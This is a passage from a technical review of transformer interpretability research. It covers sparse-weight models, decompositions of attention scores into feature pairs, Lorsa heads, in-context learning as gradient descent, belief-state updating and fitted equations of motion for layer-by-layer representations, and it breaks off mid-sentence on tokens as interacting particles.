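Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took a third approach in 2025, training transformers in which most of the weights have to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. A neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. If only one in a hundred of these weights were nonzero, the neuron would have about 15 connections, and a person could check each one.

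Training a model to have few nonzero weights makes its original weights easier to read, with no need for a replacement model or a later decomposition. Such a model predicts text less well than an ordinary model of the same size. Making the model larger recovers some of this loss, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

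## How attention decides what to bring from other positions

Only attention moves information between positions, so an account of a layer's update has to cover the attention heads too. For each head, we need to know what it copies from an earlier position and why it copies from that position rather than another.

Different matrices are responsible for these two things. With $x_t$ for the normalised state at position $t$, and leaving out offsets and a constant scaling factor, a head adds

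$$\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{ts}\,W_OW_V\,x_s,\qquad \alpha_{ts}=\frac{e^{S_{ts}}}{\sum_{r\le t}e^{S_{tr}}},\qquad S_{ts}=(W_Qx_t)\cdot(W_Kx_s)$$

The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine the score $S_{ts}$ of each available position. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head copies.

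Attribution graphs freeze the attention weights, so they can only show what a head copied. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the "Sally" features at the first mention to the output "Sally". This edge is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to the name. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extends the graphs to explain the attention weights as well.

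### Scores as sums over pairs of features

Their method relies on the fact that, before the softmax, a score is just a product of two states. Suppose an SAE describes the state at the querying position as $x_t\approx\sum_i a_i d_i$ and the state at the attended position as $x_s\approx\sum_j b_j d_j$, where the $d$'s are feature directions and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are strengths. Multiplying out gives

$$S_{ts}\approx\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,\big(W_Qd_i\big)\cdot\big(W_Kd_j\big)$$

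Each term pairs one feature at the querying position with one at the attended position. The features' strengths depend on the text, while the dot product is fixed by the weights. In models with RoPE, the dot product also depends on the distance between the two positions. The sum is exact if we treat the SAE's constant offset and reconstruction error as extra features at each position.

In another prompt from Kamath and colleagues, the aunt's name is Mary Sue and the text stops after the second "Mary". Haiku predicts "Sue". The table uses invented numbers to show how such a score could arise. Each feature's strength is in brackets, and the last factor in each product is the fixed number.

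| Feature at the second "Mary" | "Token after 'Mary'" at "Sue" (3) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0.15 = 0.6 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

The score is the sum of all four terms, which is 5. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in Haiku, with two strong pairs and no strong contributions from the cross terms. At least two pairs therefore independently lead the heads to attend to "Sue".

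How much attention "Sue" gets depends on how its score of 5 compares with the scores of other positions. If the only other position that scores high enough to matter has a score of 2, "Sue" gets about 95% of the weight. If that position scores 8 instead, "Sue" gets about 5%, although nothing in the table has changed. Terms that are the same for every position have no effect because they cancel in the softmax. One example is the product of a query feature and the constant offset on the key side (apart from the effects of normalisation and distance).

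The expansion predates the work of Kamath and colleagues, who added a systematic way to find the heads whose scores need explaining. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used the expansion to find the SAE features behind important attention scores, and *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) identified the features through which GPT-2's heads communicate in the indirect object task.

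This is difficult in an ordinary attribution graph. If two features are ten layers apart and each layer has 12 heads, information can pass through one head or none at each layer, which gives $13^{10}$, or about 138 billion, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues therefore used an SAE at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then crosses at most one attention layer, and the contribution of head $h$ to it is

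$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^\top W_O^hW_V^h\,v_s\big)\,\alpha_{ts}^h$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the earlier and later features, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions. The disadvantage is that these edges pass through the model's own MLPs instead of transcoders. They are no longer linear, so they may describe only the prompt at hand.

### What the pairs explained in Claude 3.5 Haiku

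For "Aunt Sally", the heads that carried the name favoured name tokens, especially names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their scores, so the information available for copying stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

They had to edit roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They hypothesize that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending, as the backup heads do in the indirect object circuit.

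The explanation also requires the state at "Sally" to record that this is an aunt's name. Another set of heads brings this information from the previous word. Their scores come mostly from pairing features for first names at the querying position with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." at the attended position. If a text contains several titles, "Sally" should presumably attend to the nearest, but the researchers left the role of position for later work.

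In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, certain heads attend more to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, especially when the context calls for a choice between options. Kamath and colleagues report that suppressing this feature on the right option's tokens and adding it to a wrong option's gave results that supported this mechanism. They couldn't fully explain how the model decides that 1945 is correct, because error terms hid the relevant inputs from other positions. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made the model offer synonyms such as "faible".

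The clearest case for explaining attention is a yes-or-no question about a banana's colour. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The two versions differed in which heads carried the information. Features at "banana" fed into the judgement in both, but differences between those features didn't explain the different answers. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalled the banana's colour and compared it with the stated one.

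"Concordance heads" carried the information for yellow, and "discordance heads" carried it for red. The banana and yellow features together raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while the banana and red features did the reverse. A graph with frozen attention would include the result of this comparison but not the comparison itself.

Kamath and colleagues then strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the query input to these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished right from wrong answers in "18+5=23?", so their role extends beyond colours. In a further check that didn't depend on the SAE, the eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$ were mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. Roughly,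 a positive eigenvalue means that two states raise the score when they agree along a certain direction.

These interventions are good evidence because they tested effects on the model's answers. Changes to the scores alone would prove little, since removing a feature always removes its terms from the sum that gives each score.

The method is less successful at explaining why a head ignored the other positions. The researchers can compute the scores at those positions, including negative terms, but have to look for the important ones by hand. The number of terms is also a problem, since 100 active features on each side give 10,000 products for every head and pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues call even their account of Mary Sue a "dramatic oversimplification", because many other feature pairs contribute.

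### Replacing attention with many simpler heads

Several heads may share one function, or one head may perform several. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features that share dimensions. It would make an explanation of each head hard to read, however well we decompose the head's attention scores.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether some units of attention span several heads by training a "multitoken transcoder" on an 18-layer model. Each of its features detects something at one position and moves it to others, using a weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse and more often connected tokens with no apparent relation. An SAE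 trained jointly on the value vectors of two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs, which suggests that some units of attention span layers too.

Multitoken transcoders reuse the model's attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns arise. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to train a complete substitute for an attention layer, made of many simple heads, but ran into training problems they couldn't solve.

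He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got a similar design to work. Their low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, has thousands of heads, each of which reads a single direction and writes a single direction:

$$z_t^h=\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{ts}^h\,\big(w_v^h\cdot x_s\big),\qquad \mathrm{Lorsa}(x)_t=\sum_{h\in\mathrm{top}\text{-}K}z_t^h\,w_o^h$$

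Only the $K$ heads with the largest $z_t^h$ contribute at a position. Training minimises the squared difference from the original attention output.

| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Active Lorsa heads per token | Separate sets of query and key weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 | 256 |

As the last column shows, the heads aren't fully independent. Groups of 64 or 128 share query and key weights, so they attend to the same positions. He and colleagues would have preferred one-dimensional queries and keys as well, but the error rose sharply when these had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. Jermyn and colleagues similarly couldn't closely match attention patterns using a reasonable number of active pairs of one-dimensional query and key features, and about a thousand features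 for repeating earlier text accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. So what determines where a head attends seems harder to compress than the information it copies.

In a comparison of training set-ups, Lorsa left 11.2–12.4% of the variance in the attention output unexplained. Its errors were generally larger than those of SAEs trained on the same layers, although the SAEs had the easier task. Lorsa heads were about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons of interpretability, they scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15.

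Some Lorsa heads have very specific functions. For the prompt "36+62=" in Llama 3.1 8B, three of them bring the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

A low error doesn't show that Lorsa computes attention the way the model does. The 12.4% figure comes from a version that kept the original query and key weights, and versions that could learn new ones did slightly better. He et al. conclude that Lorsa learns information that the original query and key weights don't contain. A new attention pattern may accurately summarise several heads working together, or it may be a shortcut that the model doesn't use. We could make an exact replacement for a Pythia-160M layer by splitting each of its 12 heads into its 64 value dimensions.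 This would give 768 one-dimensional heads with the model's own attention patterns, but all would be active on every token.

Most Lorsa heads never became active, which wasted much of the training. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to the random starting weights, because attention outputs occupy only a small part of the available space. Choosing starting weights inside that part greatly reduced the number of inactive parameters and improved the reconstruction.

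Lorsa can be combined with transcoders to replace both halves of a layer. He and colleagues did this for a two-layer transformer and recovered a clear circuit for repeating earlier text, but the model was too weak to show much else. Their group, OpenMOSS, has since built "complete replacement models" for Qwen3-1.7B, whose release Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates to April 2026. The resulting graphs have nodes for both Lorsa heads and transcoder features, and list the feature pairs that contributed most to each head's attention, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. That page gives no reconstruction error for the combined model, in which errors from both replacements could accumulate.

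### Attending to the previous token

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid a replacement by applying their parameter decomposition to the query and key matrices themselves. The matrices of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, so a subcomponent can extend across several heads. It still reads one direction $v$, but its output vector has a separate part $u^h$ for each head. The score in head $h$ is then

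$$S_{ts}^h=\sum_{c,k}\big(v_c^Q\cdot x_t\big)\,\big(u_c^{Q,h}\cdot R_\tau\,u_k^{K,h}\big)\,\big(v_k^K\cdot x_s\big)$$

where $R_\tau$ is the RoPE rotation for a distance of $\tau$ tokens. This has the same form as the expansion into feature pairs, but the pairs now come from the weights. In layer 1 of their four-layer model, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents are in use, so each head's score is a sum of at most 720 terms.

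Many language models have a "previous token head", which gives most of its attention to the token just before the current one. In this model, it is head 1 of layer 1, which gives that token about 60% of its attention. Other heads in the layer also give the previous token substantial attention, which raises the question of whether the heads share a mechanism or have separate ones.

The largest subcomponents are query 316 and key 329. VPD marks them as important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively, so their presence gives little information about the text. Their interaction depends on distance. In several heads, it is strong for the most recent tokens and weak or negative for tokens further back.

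As a simplified example, suppose one pair of coordinates turns by 60 degrees per token, and the query and key vectors line up at a distance of one token. At a distance of τ tokens, their dot product is then proportional to $\cos(60^\circ(\tau-1))$, which is 1 at a distance of one, ½ at two and −½ at three. It returns to 1 at a distance of seven, so other coordinates, turning at different speeds, have to cancel the later peaks.

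To test the mechanism, Bushnaq and colleagues first removed query subcomponents one at a time and measured average attention over a set of prompts. Removing query 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. They then subtracted only the contribution of the pair 316 and 329 from the attention scores on individual prompts, and attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

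The second test is needed because query 316 also interacts with other keys, so removing it affects more than this one pair. Together, the tests are convincing evidence that the heads share a mechanism for choosing the previous token. But they measure attention weights, not predictions, so they don't show how much the mechanism contributes to the model's output.

If the heads choose the same position for the same reason, they might all copy the same information. To check, the researchers compared the parts of the state that each head's value and output matrices read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. The parts the heads read from overlapped about as much as random ones would, or slightly less, and the parts they wrote to overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly more. This weakly suggests that each head carries different information from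 the previous token. A single head can read only a small part of the state, so using several heads would let the model bring more of it forward.

### The head as a unit of explanation

Head 1 also takes part in other behaviours. Query 316 interacts with key 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this pair makes several heads attend to an earlier boundary in the text. How far back they tend to attend differs from head to head. The label "previous token head" therefore describes most of what head 1 does, but it omits the rest of that head's behaviour and the other heads that also attend to the previous token.

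Some behaviours are shared by fewer heads. In the same layer, query 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and interacts with keys for "it" and "there" to detect phrases like "it is" and "there are". This happens mainly in head 3 and to a lesser extent in head 5. The detector is rather crude, as it sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Lorsa gives a similarly mixed picture for Pythia-160M. He and colleagues counted how many original heads it took to account for 90% of each Lorsa head. For about half, one original head was enough. About a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. (The main text of the paper says that only about 25% of the units span several heads, but the detailed analysis puts it at half.)

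Treating heads as units is therefore often reasonable, but it needs checking in each case. If a behaviour spans several heads, ablating one may have little effect, and a researcher may dismiss that head as a result. If a head does several things, a label based on one type of prompt may be wrong elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues say that their labels describe what heads do on the prompt under study, and that they don't expect the heads to do only that on other text.

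The explanation still has to include heads, because each has its own softmax. Positions compete for attention within a head, so the same contribution to a score can have a large effect in one head and almost none in another, depending on the competing scores. Researchers also still find it useful to study heads individually, and *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for doing so. A good explanation of attention to the previous token needs both one pair of subcomponents to explain why the heads attend there and a separate account of what each head copies.

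## Describing the layers as steps of a procedure or a law of motion

Explaining every head and every MLP would give us a long list of separate explanations. Some researchers instead look for a single rule that covers the whole sequence of updates. The rule might be a known procedure, with each layer carrying out one step, or an equation of motion, which treats the state as a moving point and the layer number as time. A correct rule would be far shorter than the list. But many rules can fit the same behaviour, so we also need to know what a rule predicts for a single input and after someone edits a state, and whether another rule fits as well.

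### Gradient descent in the forward pass

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues propose that the layers do this by gradient descent, the same procedure developers use to train networks. Gradient descent improves a predictor in steps, each of which changes the predictor's weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

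Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output at $x=3$. The predictor is $y=wx$, and the error is half the sum of its squared mistakes on the examples. One step of size $\eta$ is then

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\sum_i(wx_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

If $w$ starts at 0 and $\eta=0.1$, the first step gives a weight of 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, so the prediction at $x=3$ is 3. A second step raises the weight to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6.

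An attention layer can produce the same numbers if we remove the softmax, so that each attention weight is simply the dot product of a query and a key. Von Oswald and colleagues call this linear attention. Each example is one token that contains both $x_i$ and $y_i$. The inputs serve as keys and the targets as values, and the layer computes

$$0.1\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot 3)=0.1\,(2\times3+4\times6)=3$$

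The layer also subtracts the new weight's predictions from the examples' targets, so the targets 2 and 4 become the remaining errors, 1 and 2. A second layer with the same weights adds 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5, which brings the total to 4.5, as in the second step of gradient descent. The weight $w$ never appears in any state.

To see whether training finds this solution, the researchers trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions closely matched one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size. The trained weights also matched the hand-built ones after a correction for scale. The match held for inputs of a different size from those in training, and when the researchers applied the layer repeatedly with a damping factor, although they had trained it for a single application.

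The tests with different input sizes are important because another procedure could give the same answer on one prompt. Suppose a Bayesian learner assumes in advance that $w$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the targets contain noise with variance 5. Its best estimate is

$$w=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+5}=\frac{10}{5+5}=1$$

This also predicts 3. But if we double the examples to (2, 4) and (4, 8), one step of gradient descent gives a weight of 4 and predicts 12, while the Bayesian estimate gives a weight of 1.6 and predicts 4.8. In von Oswald and colleagues' tests, the errors of the trained layer and of gradient descent grew together as the inputs got larger.

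Gradient descent is clearly the better description of this toy layer, but its architecture allows few alternatives. Linear attention can only multiply and add, so one layer can't carry out the division in the Bayesian formula. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single step is the best rule for one layer of linear attention, so we should expect successful training to find it. The result of that step is also a sum of the known answers, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one, so one could reasonably describe the layer as comparing examples rather than learning from them.

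Deeper models fit the original hypothesis less well. They made smaller errors than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. To match them, the researchers used a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

The columns of $X$ are the examples' inputs. For a suitable $\gamma$, the transformation shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so one step size works better for all directions. With a separate step size and $\gamma$ for each layer (ten numbers in total), GD++ matched a five-layer model almost perfectly. But those numbers were tuned to fit, and the simple correction that had aligned one layer's weights with the hand-built ones no longer worked.

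The match also got worse with softmax attention and LayerNorm, which real models use. In real prompts, an input and its answer usually occupy different tokens. When the researchers separated them this way, a two-layer model reached the error of one step rather than two. Its first layer had become sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests that this layer copied each input and its answer into the same token and only the second layer did the learning.

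Researchers disagree about whether language models learn from prompts in this way. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes gradient descent and Bayesian inference as competing accounts. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists papers on both sides, including one by Dai and colleagues that argues GPT models implicitly perform gradient descent and one by Xie and colleagues that explains in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a form of gradient descent for classification with softmax attention, so the idea doesn't depend on linear attention.

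Part of the claim is true by algebra. Suppose a head has attention weights $\alpha_s$, which add up to 1, and would copy the vector $v_s$ from position $s$. Consider the loss

$$\tfrac12\sum_s\alpha_s\lVert z-v_s\rVert^2$$

One step of gradient descent from $z=0$, with step size 1, gives $z=\sum_s\alpha_sv_s$, which is the head's output. In this sense every attention head performs gradient descent on every text, even one with no examples to learn from. The hypothesis is informative only if the loss measures the error on the examples in the prompt.

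We could test that version's prediction by editing a state. Checking that final answers agree can't replace this test. In the two-layer example, if we change the remaining error on (1, 2) from 1 to 2 after the first layer, the second layer should raise the final prediction by 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3. For a language model, a researcher would first have to find where the states store such errors, if they store them at all.

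### Belief updating

A more detailed Bayesian account comes from models trained on data generated by a known hidden process. One such process is a hidden Markov model, which produces a sequence of tokens. Its hidden state changes at random and influences which token appears. Someone who sees only the tokens can predict later ones as well as possible by tracking the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities are called the belief state.

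For example, suppose the process has two hidden states, A and B. In state A it produces the token 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, and in state B the probabilities are reversed. After each token, the process switches state with probability 0.1. We start with a 50% belief in A and see a 0. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A\mid 0)=\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8$$

If we allow for a possible switch, the probability of A for the next token is 0.8×0.9 + 0.2×0.1 = 0.74. We process the next token by repeating the calculation with 0.74 in place of 0.5.

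With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the beliefs for all possible sequences can produce a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) found that a linear projection of a trained transformer's activations reproduces this pattern.

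This tells us what the states contain, but it is weak evidence about how the layers compute them. As *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains, two contexts with nearby belief states must lead to similar predictions about the future. The geometry therefore comes from the data, and a network that used a different procedure could still produce the same geometry.

### How attention changes the update

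Bayes' rule is sequential, since each update needs the belief from the previous one. A single attention layer instead processes all the earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, work out what the best sum of this kind would look like. If $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens, the constrained belief after $d$ tokens is

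$$r_d=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[P(S_d\mid z_s)-\pi\big]$$

Here $P(S_d\mid z_s)$ is the belief we would have about the current hidden state if we had seen only token $z_s$. Each token's correction does not depend on the other tokens.

In the two-state process, a 0 in the latest position raises the belief in A by 0.24. A 0 one position earlier raises it by 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192, because the state may have switched since then. Each position further back multiplies the increase by 0.8 again. The table compares the two kinds of update.

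| Tokens, in order | Belief in A by Bayes' rule | Constrained sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0, 0 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 0, 1 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.86 | 1.09 |

The last sum is greater than 1, so it can't be a probability. The sum counts each 0 at full strength, while under Bayes' rule a third 0 adds little evidence beyond the first two. Something after the attention layer has to correct this, and in a transformer the MLP can.

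Piotrowski and colleagues tested the account on one-layer transformers trained on a family of processes called Mess3. Each process has three hidden states and three tokens, and moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$. Each correction should be $1-3x$ times the one after it, or 0.55 times for $x=0.15$. The attention weights fell at about this rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The vectors that the head copied formed three clusters, one for each token, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. After the attention layer, the network's states formed a fractal close to the one predicted by the constrained sum, and after the MLP they formed the one predicted by Bayes' rule.

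The researchers had noticed the rate of decay before they derived the full theory, so the match in attention weights isn't an independent prediction. Processes with $x$ above 1/3 provide a stronger test. For these, the factor $1-3x$ is negative, so the corrections alternate in sign with distance. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce this pattern, but two heads that copy opposite vectors can. In the experiments, models with one head failed to form the right geometry when $x$ was 0.5. Models with two heads succeeded, and the heads' attention patterns combined in the predicted way.

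The account makes a prediction for each input. In the two-state example, changing the previous token from 1 to 0 should raise the constrained sum by 0.384, whatever the rest of the sequence. Under the full Bayesian update, the size of the change depends on the other tokens. We can use this difference to check which calculation a layer has completed. Piotrowski and colleagues varied the process and the number of heads but did not report editing a state during a run.

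The theory explains much less about the MLP. Piotrowski and colleagues describe its effect as a smooth stretching and compression of the first fractal into the second, and leave a full mathematical description to later work. We therefore know what the MLP should do, but not how its neurons do it. There are also smaller mismatches. The predicted embeddings for the first two positions have the wrong sign. The predicted fractal closely matches the observed one when each hidden state produces its own token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, but the match gradually worsens outside that range. The detailed correspondence also no longer holds when the first layer has many heads.

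### Belief states in language models

Nobody knows the hidden process behind natural text, so researchers have to introduce one. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trains a student model on text from a teacher that the experimenters steer using a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring. They then use 4,000 documents to fit a linear map from the student's internal states to the beliefs of an ideal observer. On another 1,000 documents, the map recovers a noisier version of those beliefs.

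The student's $R^2$ was only about 0.08 higher than that of a control model that had seen the same eight states but hadn't learned how one leads to the next. After enough text from one state, a model can recognise that state from the words alone, without updating an earlier belief. The researchers attribute the difference to the student's knowledge of how states follow one another, so only the difference supports the belief-updating account over simple recognition.

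Another rival model uses only the last few tokens. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses this as the baseline when testing language models on sequences from hidden Markov models. If the two-state process switched with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, a token's correction would be multiplied by 0.2 at each position. The last two or three tokens would then contain nearly all the useful information, so success on that process would hardly distinguish the rival models.

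Longer sequences can help distinguish a general procedure from a memorised one. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) trains models to output beliefs over 20 observations, then tests them on longer sequences. A model that has learned a recursive rule should be able to continue past 20, but one that has learned a separate calculation for each position may not. Passing this test would not show which steps the layers carry out.

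### An equation fitted to trajectories

Gradient descent and belief updating give each step a purpose. An equation of motion only describes where the states go. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of chunks of 50 tokens and recorded the last token's state after each of the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. The states moved as a bundle along a common path, with individual variation around it. The researchers describe the movement from layer $t$ to layer $t+\tau$ as

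$$x(t+\tau)=R(t+\tau)\,\Lambda(t,\tau)\,R(t)^\top x(t)+w(t,\tau)$$

The columns of $R(t)$ are the main axes of the cloud of states at layer $t$. The rule expresses a state in terms of those axes, uses $\Lambda$ to stretch each coordinate by as much as the whole cloud stretches, and then applies the axes of the later layer. The term $w$ stands for everything this linear map misses. Sarfati and colleagues model it as random noise from a normal distribution, with the same variance in every coordinate:

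$$\mathrm{Var}(w_i)=\alpha\,e^{\lambda(t+\tau)},\qquad \alpha\approx0.64,\quad\lambda\approx0.18$$

The noise represents the information that the equation leaves out, including everything that attention brings from the other 49 tokens. The model's own calculation isn't random. Because of the missing information, we can use the equation to predict how a large collection of prompts will spread out, but not where one particular prompt will go. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a text may lie in its deviation from the common path, which their equation treats as noise.

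A linear classifier could barely distinguish the predicted states from the real ones, with accuracies between 46% and 61%. This is weaker support for the rule than it seems. The rule uses the real cloud's axes and sizes at the later layer, so the predicted cloud has the right overall shape even if individual predictions are wrong. For example, suppose the states at one layer are single numbers spread evenly around zero, and the layer multiplies each by −2. The cloud becomes twice as wide, so the rule could multiply every state by 2, which would reproduce the cloud perfectly but get the sign of every state wrong.

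The noise terms are also inconsistent. The measured errors depended on the layer being predicted but not on the starting layer, so the formula gives the error at layer 12 a variance of about 5.5 per coordinate, whether the prediction starts from layer 11 or layer 4. Sarfati and colleagues then turn the rule into a Langevin equation, a standard physics equation for a particle that drifts while random collisions push it about. In the Langevin equation, noise accumulates over time, and the step from layer 11 to layer 12 adds a variance of only about 0.9, far less than the formula gives for the same step.

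The equation describes a pattern that training produces. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the states moved along nearly straight, parallel paths, and the errors didn't follow the noise formula. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models behaved much like the trained GPT-2, although the last layers of Mistral and the Llama 3.2 models didn't fit the pattern. Random strings of tokens followed a path close to that of ordinary text, which means that much of the common movement doesn't depend on the text making sense.

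The equation also has more parameters than its short form suggests. The noise needs only two constants, but the axes for 24 layers take about 25 million numbers, since each $R(t)$ is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. A planet follows the same law at every moment, but each layer of a transformer has its own weights, as *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out. A description with a new matrix for every layer is closer to a list of fitted linear maps than to a single law.

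### A test of the equation of motion

Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, tested several of these assumptions on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. He averaged the states at all the positions where a given token comes next, which gave each token in the vocabulary one path through the layers. For "dog", the average includes the states at "the" in "he walked the dog" and at "her" in "she fed her dog". He then fitted rules to 80% of the tokens and used them to predict the updates for the rest.

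In a reduced space of 16 dimensions, a quadratic rule fit the update better than a linear one at all 12 steps of the smaller model, with a median $R^2$ of 0.83 compared with 0.69. But the reduction caused most of this difference. When Quemy repeated the test on artificial paths that followed a linear rule in the full space, the quadratic rule still fit better every time, by 88% of the original margin. In the full space, only about 3% of the update of an averaged path was nonlinear, compared with a median of 17% for individual states. Averaging over contexts therefore hides much of the nonlinear processing that an explanation of a layer needs to include.

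Quemy also tested the intuitive idea that each layer moves states towards regions where many other states already lie. If this were true, every update would have a positive dot product with the direction of increasing density. In artificial data that followed this rule, every update did. In Pythia-160M, only 48% did, compared with 49% after he paired each update with the density direction of another token. This is good evidence against the idea for averaged paths, and a smaller check on individual states gave a similar result.

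In the most demanding test, Quemy generated whole paths by starting with real states at layer 0 and applying the fitted rule 12 times, drawing new noise at each step. These states were too close together, with about half the real spread in the middle of the network and a quarter at the end. The likely reason is that the rule's errors on real tokens aren't independent from layer to layer. Suppose a token's true update differs from the rule by the same amount $c$ at every layer. After 12 layers the total difference is $12c$, while 12 independent errors of that size typically add up to only about $3.5c$. When Quemy gave each artificial path the complete sequence of errors from one real token, the spread was nearly right until the last step.

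The "noise" thus includes lasting information about which token the state belongs to. An equation that draws new noise at each layer discards that information, which we would need to predict a single path. Quemy's own rule also has this problem. He doesn't know whether attention or the MLPs produce the nonlinear part.

### Rotations and attractors

Other researchers measure the movement without fitting a complete equation. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the state of Llama 3.1 8B before each attention block and each MLP, which gave 64 stages. The values of individual coordinates were strongly correlated from one stage to the next, and the updates grew larger towards the end of the network. We would expect this correlation when each block adds a relatively small vector to the state.

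They also plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change. The curves turned about 10.7 times on average over the 64 stages. When they shuffled the order of the stages, the average fell to about zero, and they interpreted the turning as evidence of unstable periodic orbits. But almost any fluctuating quantity turns in this kind of plot, because its point moves right in the upper half while the value is rising and left in the lower half while it is falling. A running sum of independent random steps would turn about 11 times over 64 stages by the same count, if we estimate its rate of change from the values just before and after. The shuffled control doesn't rule out this explanation, so the turning is no evidence of an organised computation.

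Fernando and Guitchounts also intervened on the state by moving it to different points on a two-dimensional plane and following it through the remaining layers. In early layers, the state tended to move back towards its usual path, as if towards an attractor. This is more informative than the correlations because it describes a response to a change. However, they used one standard prompt, and the plane contains only a small part of a 4,096-dimensional state. We also can't tell from this tendency which information the layers restored, or whether the model's output recovered.

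Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, report another kind of attractor-like behaviour, in which the paths of prompts with related meanings moved closer together in the middle and later layers. An attractor could cause this convergence, but a network that computes similar features for similar prompts would also produce it. To distinguish the two, one would have to push a state off its path and see whether it returns.

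### Tokens as interacting particles

A law of motion can also come from the formula for attention instead of from measurements. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat each token's state as a particle, and attention as a force between particles. If normalisation keeps every state at length one, the particles move on a sphere according to

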